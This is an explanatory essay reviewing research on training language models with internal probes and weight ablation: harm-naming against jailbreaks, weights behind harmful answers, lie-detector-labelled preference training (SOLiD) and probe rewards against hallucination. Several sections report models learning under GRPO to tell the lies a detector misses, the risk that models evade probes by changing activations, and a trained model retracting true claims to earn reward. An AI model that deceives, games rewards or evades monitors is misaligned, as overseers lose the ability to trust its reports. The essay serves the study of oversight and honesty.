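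Yang and colleagues also present a theorem about erasing harm that is too strong. They claim that if activations contain any information about harm, the least damaging way to remove all of it is to replace every activation with the same constant, which would erase everything else as well. But in the four-point example, setting the second coordinate to zero makes it impossible to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and leaves the first coordinate intact. The example supports only the weaker claim that erasing a non-linear concept can destroy useful information, in this case whatever else the second coordinate encoded.

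The proposed remedy is to train the model to name the harm in a request before answering. For example, when asked how to evade the police, the model first lists "evading law enforcement" as a concept and then refuses. After this training, plain and disguised harmful requests lay closer together in the plot and further from harmless ones. With one fine-tuning method, the average success rate of jailbreaks on Llama fell from 44.9% to 10.4%. When the training examples all named the same generic concept, every type of jailbreak succeeded more often, so naming the particular harm seems to matter.

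The model may have refused more reliably just because it reasoned before answering, whether or not the boundary changed. But if naming harms does make them easier to separate linearly, a trainer could start with this kind of training and then fit a direction.

### Weights that different harms share

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, studied weights instead of activations. They looked for the weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers, giving each weight W the score

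I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's loss on harmful answers, which is high when the model finds them improbable. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). If a weight is 0.2 and the slope of the loss is −0.5, the score is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This came to between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

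A model that refuses a request may still be able to give a harmful answer, so the researchers wrote the first words of each answer for it. In a stricter test, they also disabled the model's refusals. Removing the weights then cut the harmfulness of answers by 97% in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. The method could not isolate factual recall in the same way, so it doesn't make every ability look separable.

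To test whether different harms share these weights, Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using one kind of harm and tested the model on another. They excluded prompts that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights chosen for any one kind substantially reduced harmful answers of every other kind. For instance, removing those chosen for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

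Different kinds of harmful answers could depend on the same weights even if the model has no single concept of harm. Removing the weights also affected harmless answers. Llama then refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%, and Qwen2.5 14B apologised before answering most of them. The weights may instead help the model answer questions on subjects where it has learned to be cautious.

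Orgad and colleagues' weight study is compatible with both studies of directions. Shah and colleagues measured how much of their probes' length lay along one direction. That share can be close to the full length even if each kind of harm also has a smaller component of its own. The Olmo study compared the angles between directions, which still reflect those smaller components. Orgad and colleagues measured which weights the model needs to produce an answer. A model could represent weapons and privacy violations differently while reading a request and still use the same weights to write either answer.

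### How safety training gathers the weights together

Orgad and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they achieved while trivia accuracy fell by no more than 10 percentage points. In both columns, they supplied the start of each answer.

| Model | Refusals left in place | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.2% | – |
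| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 97.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Mistral 7B, chat, no specific safety training | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, early base | 47.1% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, after fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

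In Llama and Olmo, safety training made the ability to write harmful answers much easier to remove without damaging other abilities. Qwen is an exception, because removal worked as well in its base model as in its chat model. The base model already refused or added warnings in 48% of its answers, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to material in its pretraining data.

Fine-tuning Olmo on example answers seems mainly to have taught it to refuse, because most of the benefit disappeared once refusals were disabled. After preference training, the benefit remained even with refusals disabled. Preference training uses only judgements about answers, so feedback may be able to concentrate a harmful ability in a few weights without anyone first locating that ability. But Orgad and colleagues did not isolate preference training from other differences between the stages, and longer training of another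 kind might have had the same effect.

### Producing harm and recognising it

The weights a model uses to produce harmful answers are largely separate from those it uses to recognise or explain harm. Orgad and colleagues removed the first set, then asked the models whether requests were harmful and why. The models now refused many of these questions, so the researchers again supplied the opening words of the answers.

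| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests judged harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |

Both models could still recognise harm and explain it fairly well. The separation was incomplete, though, since Llama now classified almost a third of harmless requests as harmful. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the harmful answers, which suggests that much of the underlying knowledge remained in the models.

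Removing the weights behind refusal, by contrast, left the models able to write harmful answers fluently but made them worse at explaining what was wrong with a request. In one case, Qwen objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean software taken from pirate ships.

Feedback on how well a model recognises harm may therefore change different things from feedback on its answers. Rewarding a model for identifying harmful requests could improve its judgement while leaving it just as able to answer them. Probes fitted to requests, such as Shah and colleagues' 55, have the same limitation as training targets, because they measure how the model represents a request and not its ability to answer it. Penalising harmful answers acts more directly on that ability, and Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that a model could lose much of it and still be useful for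 moderating content. But they got those results by removing selected weights, and ordinary training, which can change all the weights at once, may not have the same effect.

Emergent misalignment seems to depend on yet another set of weights. Orgad and colleagues studied it with three collections of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. For each collection, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and used the copy's answers to 1,000 other prompts to choose weights to remove from the original model. When they then fine-tuned the original, without those weights, on the same 5,000 examples, it still learned to give bad advice on that subject, but misbehaved less on unrelated subjects in every condition. Weights chosen with one collection often worked for another.

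Removing the weights behind harmful answers, by contrast, reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less. This suggests that complying with harmful requests and volunteering bad advice each rely on weights shared across subjects, but that the two sets of weights are mostly different. Training a model not to comply with harmful requests may therefore do little to stop bad behaviour from spreading after narrow fine-tuning.

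## A lie detector used to label training data

HARC put readings of harm directly into the loss. A probe can also influence training less directly, by helping to decide which of two answers a dataset marks as better. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with a lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and a rater who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to the truth. Checking can be expensive. Examining a coding agent's transcript in detail, for example, could cost thousands of dollars (Cundy, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*). A rater who skips the check will tend to prefer the dishonest answer, because it can report a success the model never achieved.

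The method, SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors), reserves the expensive checks for suspicious answers.

1. Careful labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer fits a linear probe to the model's activations on them.
2. The probe scores the other answers in the dataset and flags those above a threshold.
3. A careful labeller, who recognises lies and penalises them, rates the flagged answers. A cheap labeller, who prefers lies, rates the rest.
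4. The developer trains the model on these ratings.

The probe's scores affect the model only through the labels and are never used as rewards. The probe computes them from the original model's activations on existing answers, so training can't lower a score by rotating the activations.

### Answers that contradict the context

Cundy and Gleave had GPT-4o and two other commercial models write the dataset, DolusChat. Each of its roughly 65,000 examples has a prompt, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the assistant in an entertainment app has access to a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children on 1 September. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with the recommendations. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%.

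An answer is "deceptive" here if the preceding context directly contradicts it. This makes the labels fairly clear, but it isn't the same as falsehood, since an answer could match the log and still be false if the log were wrong. The definition also doesn't refer to what the model believes, though a capable model with the log in its prompt is unlikely to contradict it out of ignorance.

The probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream at the middle layer, read at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5% of the examples, kept another 5% for evaluation and used the remaining 58,500 for training. The probe's AUROC was 0.993 for Llama 3.1 8B, their main model. It flagged about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a rate of 1%.

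To see what the probe responded to, they rewrote the answers to one test prompt, in which a museum visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified a company's environmental record. The prompt states that the record is made up. The probe gave the lie that auditors had verified it a probability of deception above 0.9999. Negating the sentence made it true and lowered the probability to almost zero. The lie also scored above 0.999 in Russian and in rhymed verse. This is only one example, and Cundy and Gleave found that the probe also relied partly on wording, but a few telltale English words could hardly explain these results.

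### What a lie earns

Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed rewards. An undetected lie earns 2, a truthful answer earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. If the detector catches each lie at random with probability p, lying earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is more than the 1 for honesty only when p is below one third. With a detector that catches 80% of lies, lying earns −0.4.

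This calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that a model can tell 1,000 different lies, and that the detector catches 792 of 900 lies of one kind but only 8 of 100 lies of another. The overall detection rate is still 80%, but lies of the second kind earn 2 − 3 × 0.08 = 1.76 on average. A model that learned to tell only those lies would still earn more than an honest one.

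By the same formula, checking answers at random would also deter lying if it covered more than a third of them. In Cundy and Gleave's dataset, where half the answers are lies, the detector uses so many careful labels that using them for random checks instead would deter lying too. The detector has an advantage when lies are rarer. If one answer in ten is a lie, a detector fitted to only 300 lies needs about 18,000 careful labels for 120,000 answers, including those used to find the 300. Random checks on 18,000 answers would catch 15% of lies, so the average reward for lying would be about 1.5. With the same number of labels, the detector would catch about 80% of lies.

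To turn rewards into labels, Cundy and Gleave used a standard model of noisy choice, in which the labeller prefers the lie with probability

exp(R(lie)) / (exp(R(lie)) + exp(R(truth))).

An undetected lie then wins about 73% of comparisons with the truth, and a detected lie about 12%. The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but the formula yields 12%, which agrees with *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a post about the study. A figure of 5% would correspond to a reward gap of three points instead of two.

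### Two ways to learn from the labels

The labels mark one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers to produce a reference model, then compared two algorithms for preference training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the existing pairs to make each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the model writes no answers during this training. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, a second network called the reward model first learns from the pairs to predict how much labellers will like an answer. The model then writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. Because GRPO trains on answers the model writes, it can reinforce kinds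 of answer that are rare in the dataset or missing from it.

Both algorithms discourage the model from drifting too far from the reference model. In GRPO this takes the form of a penalty:

reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ. By the first section's formula for the best possible result, a reward advantage of one point multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(1/β). That factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's usual setting, and about 7 at β = 0.5. If the reference model produces one undetected lie for every 20 truthful answers, this advantage would raise undetected lies to roughly a quarter of answers at β = 0.5 and to nearly all of them at β = 0.1. Both estimates assume that the reward model can identify which lies went undetected.

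### When the trained models were honest

GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, show the range of results.

| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
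| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In *Avoiding AI Deception*, models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and became mostly honest when it caught more than 90%. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and in no more than 65% even with weak detectors. A stronger KL penalty also reduced lying with GRPO, but made no clear difference with DPO. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's weight, β, from near zero to 0.5 cut the share of GRPO answers that were lies from 95% to about 25%.

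The original Llama 3.1 8B already lied in 22% of its answers, often because the prompt stated that somebody had compromised the assistant and was forcing it to lie. DPO raised the rate only slightly, to just under 25%, even though the labeller prefers lies. GRPO with the best detectors lowered it to 8%, which is a clear improvement.

DPO's results are close to those expected of a model that learned only the average preference in the data. If the detector catches 80% of lies, the lie is preferred in 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 73%, or about 24%, of pairs. GRPO's results differ from what the average reward would predict. With a detector that catches 57% of lies, a lie chosen at random gets an average reward of 2 − 3 × 0.57 = 0.29, far less than the truth, yet the trained model lied almost all the time. Its lies can't have been a random selection, which means training had led it to the ones that the detector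 missed.

A good detector seems to have prevented this mainly by leaving the reward model too few undetected lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 lies in the training data, a detector that catches 57% misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses only about 2,900. Cundy and Gleave also tried a stronger reward model that learned from the exact rewards. It recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector caught around 60% of lies, and about 35% when the detector caught 88%. With this reward model, the detector had to catch more lies before GRPO produced honest models. So part of the honesty arose because the reward model couldn't distinguish the lies that were rewarded from those that weren't, and a more capable one might learn to do so from fewer examples.

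### Fewer undetected lies in larger models

It was therefore unclear whether the method would get better or worse with scale. Larger models have more readable activations, but they also make better reward models. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a variant of GRPO on Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

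Undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the 1B Llama model to 14% in the 405B model when detectors caught 99% of lies in the training data. An answer counted as undetected deception if GPT-4o judged it deceptive and the probe, at a fixed strict threshold, did not flag it. The decline was reliable for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the resources for only one run of the largest model, but the trend held without it.

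Better detection explains only part of the drop from 34% to 14%, so the whole drop can't count as evidence that bigger models have a cleaner representation of deception. Larger models also lied less before any of this training, with deception rates ranging from around 80% in the smallest models to under 20% in the largest. Many of the small models' "lies" may be mistakes, since these models often make up details that the context doesn't contain. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two influences statistically, the reference model's rate of undetected deception mattered about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies. Training with a good detector did bring undetected deception below the reference model's level in the larger models.

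The rates also depend on the judge's definition of deception. The new study used GPT-4o with instructions to include answers that mislead by omitting important details, which the earlier judge had often not counted. For one 8B model trained with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the stricter instructions raised the measured rate from 57.5% to 74%. The two sets of instructions led to different labels on 33 answers, and a human agreed with the stricter judge on 28 of them. The detector had been trained on answers that contradict the context, so the study measured success by a broader definition of deception than the one used to train the detector.

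The activations remained readable after training. For the 8B and 70B Llama models, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted new probes to the trained models' activations, and the rates of undetected deception were the same as with the original probes. Neither study used steering to test whether the probe's direction affects what the models write. The method doesn't require it to, because the labels reward honest answers however the model produces them.

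The drawback of this freedom is that the labels also reward traits that only resemble honesty. The smallest Qwen model began nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately" and often continued with "I must inform you". Many of these answers were truthful. The truth in this dataset is usually bad news, so an apologetic opening is a good predictor of honesty.

### Detectors fitted to other data

A developer who wants to use the method on a new task may have no labelled lies from that task. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore fitted detectors to two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. One dataset was the MASK benchmark, and the other was 612 simple true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's work, presented as answers to a request for a truthful fact. In their online summary, they report the share of truthful answers that each detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was low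 enough to catch 90% of lies.

| Detector fitted to | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | – |

A detector that flagged answers at random would have to flag 90% of the truthful ones to catch 90% of the lies. Compared with that, the Llama detectors transferred quite well, and the worst Qwen detectors were only moderately better than guessing. If 100 of 1,000 answers were lies, the detector with a false positive rate of 0.3% would flag 90 lies and about 3 truthful answers. One with a rate of 67% would flag 90 lies and 603 truthful answers, so the careful labeller would have to read most of the dataset.

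Models trained with the transferred detectors showed about as little undetected deception as models trained with the original ones. On its own, this is weak evidence that the detectors respond to the same property, because a threshold low enough to catch 90% of lies sends those lies to the careful labeller however many truthful answers it also flags. The false positive rate is the better measure of whether a direction separates deception from honesty on new data.

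Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to each conversation before reading the activations. In Llama, this greatly improved how well the detector fitted to simple statements transferred, but in Qwen it made detectors somewhat worse on every dataset. The direction a researcher finds depends on what the model is doing when the probe reads its activations, as it did when Poulis and colleagues put questions around statements about cities.

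Even a poor detector can push a model towards honesty. SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version of the method, has no careful labeller and gives −1 to every flagged answer, whether or not it is a lie. With the MASK detector on the 8B Llama model, about half of the truthful answers were flagged at the highest setting, but the trained model told no more undetected lies than under the full method. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not establish why, though the choice formula offers a partial explanation.

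| Truthful answer | Deceptive answer | How often the lie wins |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Flagged | 12% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 50% |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 73% |
| Flagged | Not flagged | 95% |

If the detector flags 99% of lies and 50% of truthful answers, and its errors on the two are unrelated, almost all pairs fall into the top two rows. The lie then wins in about 31% of all pairs. The labels are noisy, but the truthful answer still wins about twice as often as the lie.

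This works because every pair in DolusChat contains one truthful answer and one lie. In ordinary preference data both answers are often honest, so a false positive would teach the model to avoid whatever property of the honest answer triggered the detector. Cundy and Gleave had already warned that false positives could be harmful in this version, after one of their models became much more deceptive with a detector set to catch 95% of lies. The larger study did not reproduce that result.

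### Text that the model did not write

The commercial models that wrote DolusChat produced short, tidy answers. A model may process a lie it reads in such an answer differently from one it writes itself. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the 8B and 70B Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. They usually got the deceptive answers by adding an instruction to deceive, which they removed before using the answers.

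Detectors did worst when they were fitted to the original DolusChat answers and applied to the model's own. In the 8B model, such a detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers when set to catch most lies. Detectors fitted to each model's own answers did much better on those answers. Only the writer differed between the two sets of answers, while the topics, prompts and definition of deception stayed the same. The first detector must therefore have relied partly on features of the original answers, such as their length or style, that have nothing to do with deception. Its near-perfect AUROC on DolusChat is thus a poor guide to how well it tracks deception. Von Klinski and colleagues likewise found that the eight published detectors they compared differed most in the composition of their training data.

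### Lies that nobody asked for

Even a detector fitted to the model's own answers had learned mostly from lies the model was instructed to tell. Some of these lies are theatrical, such as one that opens with a nervous smile in asterisks. In the test data, the 8B model gave 271 of its 2,979 deceptive answers without being instructed to deceive, and the 70B model gave 122 of its 2,928. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often the detector scored a deceptive answer higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt.

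| Detector fitted to | Lies without instruction, 8B | Lies without instruction, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original DolusChat answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| The model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The same measure was between 0.90 and 1.00 for lies told on instruction. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the 8B model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the 70B model's.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies are subtle. In one, the model admits to a religious leader that explosives got through its checks, almost exactly as the truthful answer does. An automated judge had labelled these answers, and some may not be lies. But a cheap labeller is most likely to miss subtle lies, so the method most needs a detector that catches them. If the detector caught 9% of uninstructed lies during training, as it did here,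 those lies would earn an average reward of 2 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.73, well above the reward for honesty.

The results are compatible with different kinds of deception having something in common. Llama detectors fitted to MASK or to simple facts caught lies in DolusChat with tolerable drawbacks. Many of the specialised probes that Natarajan and colleagues built also worked on kinds of deception they were not designed for, such as hoaxes and forgery, which suggested a common signal of deceptive intent. If such a signal exists, however, it may be much stronger when a model is instructed to lie than when it only has an ordinary incentive to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared the two settings and found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it, so even a probe that worked in both might not identify what makes a model deceive.

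Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend training detectors on more varied data, drawn from the task at hand and from the model's own answers. This may not be enough for unfamiliar kinds of lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned lie detectors on lies generated by open models. On cases unlike the training data, the detectors barely did better than models that were only prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often beat them.

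## Probe readings used as rewards against false claims

SOLiD's lie detector scored each answer once, before training began. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, instead used probe readings to reward text that the model wrote during training. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false details that models make up in long factual answers. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google, and reported that the complete system cut false claims by 58%.

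It is hard to train a model to stop making false claims because checking claims is slow. Tests can check a program in seconds, but checking a biography means looking up every name and date in it. The answers in this study contained more than 60 checkable claims on average.

### One claim, from draft to reward

In an answer about the actress Grace Kelly, Gemma wrote that the young Kelly often staged amateur plays at her family's sprawling estate, "Kylemore Manor". Gemma made up the estate. The training method handles a claim like this in five steps.

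1. Locate it. One probe predicts, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before. This marks off the words about the estate.
2. Classify it. A second probe reads the activations over those words and estimates the probability that the claim is false. The method acts on estimates of 0.7 or more.
3. Reconsider it. A separate prompt shows Gemma the question, the answer so far and the suspect claim, and presents the answer as a student's work. Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation. In this case it wrote "actually, let me check that", denied that the estate existed and added that Kelly trained at the American Academy of Dramatic Arts in New York.
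4. Score the change. A third probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one. A fourth does the same for retractions, which only have to withdraw the right detail.
5. Update the model. Gemma writes 32 continuations for each suspect claim and, as in GRPO, training reinforces those that beat the group's average. If the average were 0.40 and the correction above scored 0.90, that correction would become more probable.

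Training ran for 360 updates, each based on 32,768 continuations.

The labels for all four probes came from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma first answered each of about 21,000 questions four times, on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini extracted nearly five million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65.5% of them and rejected 22.9%. It left the rest undecided, including those on which the two checks disagreed.

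Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to deal with the rejected claims. Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions.

| Probe | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Whether neighbouring tokens belong to one claim | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether Gemini would reject the claim | 0.94 |
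| Correction | Whether Gemini would accept the correction | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether Gemini would accept the retraction | 0.88 |

Prasad and colleagues also found the probes fairly well calibrated. Calibration matters more when a probe's score is used as a reward than when it triggers an alarm, because the size of every score affects training, not just whether it crosses a threshold. Individual scores can still be badly wrong, as when one failed correction received 0.785.

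### What else the reward paid for

The probes judge only whether a continuation resolves the error, so the original Gemma also checks how it reads. Unreadable text earns −0.2, and vague text or text that mentions "the student" earns 0. A correction that passes these checks earns its probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier to get right, so they earn less:

reward = 0.65 × (probe score − λ)

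with the part in brackets held to the same limits. The value of λ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts and falls when they make up less. After 60 updates, the model was successfully retracting about half of the false claims that the monitoring had caught and successfully correcting fewer than 3%. By the end of training the figures were 36% and 17%.

The rules award points only for corrections and retractions, so a model that stands by a flagged claim earns nothing, even if the claim is true. The classification probe wrongly flags about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma stood by more than a third of these true claims, but the trained model stood by almost none, so it had learned to treat a flag as proof of an error.

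The trained model therefore sometimes corrects too much. In an answer that contained invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, an important US Supreme Court case on taxation, it retracted its mention of the case along with the details. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction near the start disrupted the rest of the answer.

### The cost of a reading

Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 updates with probes cost $3,818, for 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each. Scoring with Gemini would have required a web search for each of about 9.8 million continuations (32,768 × 300). At $35 per thousand searches, those would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much.

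This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Checking nearly five million claims twice, in batches of ten, takes about a million requests, and grading Gemma's attempts took another 660,000. If each request uses one paid search, as the paper's own estimate assumes, the labels cost about $58,000. Including this cost, the saving for a single training run is between fivefold and sixfold. The saving grows if later runs can use the same probes.

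### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text written by the model being trained, and the probes score the copy's activations rather than the trained model's own. The reward is therefore a fixed function of the text, so the model cannot increase its reward by rotating its activations unless it also changes what it writes.

Using a frozen copy of the model to produce the probe's readings differs from only keeping the probe fixed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the fixed probes read the model being trained, which could therefore evade them by changing its activations. Training doesn't change the frozen copy's activations, so the model can't evade the probe this way.

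The model being trained can still learn to write text that the copy's activations represent as a good correction when it isn't one. The copy's knowledge also limits the reward, since the probes can hardly detect that a correction is right if the original Gemma has no information about the subject.

Critics doubt that such precautions will work. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats a common warning that any technique for reading a model eventually degrades if it is used in training. Nanda wrote *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* partly in response to criticism of Goodfire. Nanda does not know whether using model internals in training would do more good than harm in the most advanced models, but considers it a mistake not to find out.

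Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanies the paper, replies that it was far easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations. The paper adds the caveat that further optimisation might reverse this. Two of the company's leaders consider the techniques immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today, according to the introduction to their interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*.

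### Where the 58% comes from

The headline figure is for a trained model running together with the probes, and most of the fall in false claims would disappear if a developer released the model without them. Prasad and colleagues divide the fall into three parts. The first is the fall when the trained model writes without interruption. The second is the further fall that occurs because the system inserts corrections and retractions as the model writes, which affects what the model writes next. The third is the number of false claims that these insertions resolve, minus the number of true claims that they wrongly reject.

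| System | Model's own writing | Effect on later text | Claims resolved, net | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with monitoring | 0 | 25.9% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained model, corrections kept out of the answer | 10.0% | 0 | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Trained model, corrections in the answer | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
| The same, choosing from 32 attempts | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

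In the last row, the model writes 32 responses to each suspect claim. The system takes the most common choice among correcting, retracting and maintaining the claim, and then uses the response with the highest probe score.

The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer. After training it made 15.8, or 9.6 when the system inserted corrections in the text. Those corrections resolved about 3.1 of the 9.6 but cast doubt on 0.9 true claims. Subtracting the net gain of 2.2 leaves 7.4. A reader would still see the resolved claims, because the system adds each correction after the mistake instead of deleting the mistake.

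The original Gemma achieves 30.9% with the same monitoring and no training, which is more than half of the 58%. For a fair comparison, the trained model achieves 56.6% when it also gets one attempt per claim, so training adds about 26 points. Ten of those points come from the model's own writing, about nine from the effect on later text and about seven from better corrections.

The corrections have a large effect on later text even when they are poor. The original Gemma resolved only about a fifth of the false claims that the monitoring caught, yet inserting its attempted corrections reduced false claims by a quarter. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the insertions make the model more careful, and the number of claims per answer did fall slightly, from 63.6 to 59.1 in the trained system. If so, repeated reminders of doubt may matter more than whether each correction is true. Inserting the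 same kind of text at random places would show how much of the effect depends on the probes.

The smallest part, the ten points from the model's own writing, is the most interesting for training because the original answers improved even though the reward applied only when the model reconsidered suspect claims. The model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the improvement did not come from saying less. In blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU's exam questions.

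### What the reward was aimed at

The classification probe comes closest to the truth readings examined in earlier sections, but it only selected the claims to reconsider, and its score was never part of the reward. The rewards came from the correction and retraction probes, which predict whether Gemini would accept a change. The model was therefore trained to respond to suspected errors in ways that Gemini would judge to be good.

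Nor did any of this require a single truth direction. Apart from the location probe, which is a small four-layer transformer, the probes use attention to decide which tokens matter. Leaving aside a rescaling of the activations, the classification probe computes

z = b + Σₖ Σₜ aₖ(t) · (uₖ · hₜ)

where hₜ is the activation at token t. Each attention head k has its own direction uₖ and its own weights aₖ(t), which depend on the activations and add up to 1. With one head and equal weights, the formula reduces to an ordinary linear probe on the average activation. The classification probe has 16 heads and reads two layers, so it can combine up to 16 directions. One might respond to invented citations and another to wrong dates, and the probe would work even if the model represented the two kinds of error in unrelated ways.

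Prasad and colleagues argue that the method works because the model already represents factuality. They say that tracking whether claims are true helps a model predict text, and that a probe with little capacity can only pick up information the model already represents. Goodfire offers several reasons why a model might hold this information and not use it. The model also writes fiction, so it may not treat a question as a request for facts. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. The model's internal checks may also have little connection to the parts that produce its output.

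The best evidence for the probes comes from comparing them with the model's own stated judgement. The original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each suspect claim, and the best was picked either by the probes or by Gemma itself, which marked the responses from 1 to 10. The probes' choices resolved 34% of the false claims that the monitoring had caught, Gemma's choices 22%, and a single response 17%. In an earlier version of the project, rewarding the model according to its own written marks made it hallucinate more. But as in the older comparisons between probes and answers, part of the gap between the probes and Gemma reflects the probe's training, here on 489,260 graded corrections.

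The result also fits a narrower explanation, that the probe detects unfamiliarity rather than falsehood. These are Gemma's own errors, and a name like "Kylemore Manor" may register as unfamiliar without registering as false. The same ambiguity applies to Azizian and colleagues' probes, which were also trained on a model's mistakes. A probe for unfamiliarity would catch inventions but miss mistakes that the model has learned as facts. In use, the monitoring missed 44% of the trained model's false claims, though nobody has established what kind they were. Tests on widely repeated errors would help distinguish the two explanations.

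The evaluation has a related weakness because Gemini used the same prompts to label the training data and to count false claims at the end. Any error it made consistently would be treated as truth both times. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this. All the test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions. The experiment is good evidence about made-up details in encyclopaedic answers, but it provides little evidence about lies.

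### Whether the readings survive training

The probes kept working on the trained model's own activations. Monitoring caught 61% of false claims when the system left corrections out of the text, compared with 62% for the original model. With corrections in the text, it caught only 56%, perhaps because the remaining errors were harder to detect. About 85% of the claims it flagged were false. When the reward probes were used to choose among 32 attempts, the success rate was 55% whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model.

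This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the same probes as a reward and later as a monitor. But it is a mild test, because the trained model's next-token probabilities differed from the original's by an average KL divergence of only 0.01 to 0.02 per token. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same problem in a preliminary run on models trained by reinforcement learning. The AUROC of a probe for unsafe requests changed by at most 0.002, but the activations were also almost identical. The paper concludes that models this similar to the original can't show whether a probe would still work after larger changes.

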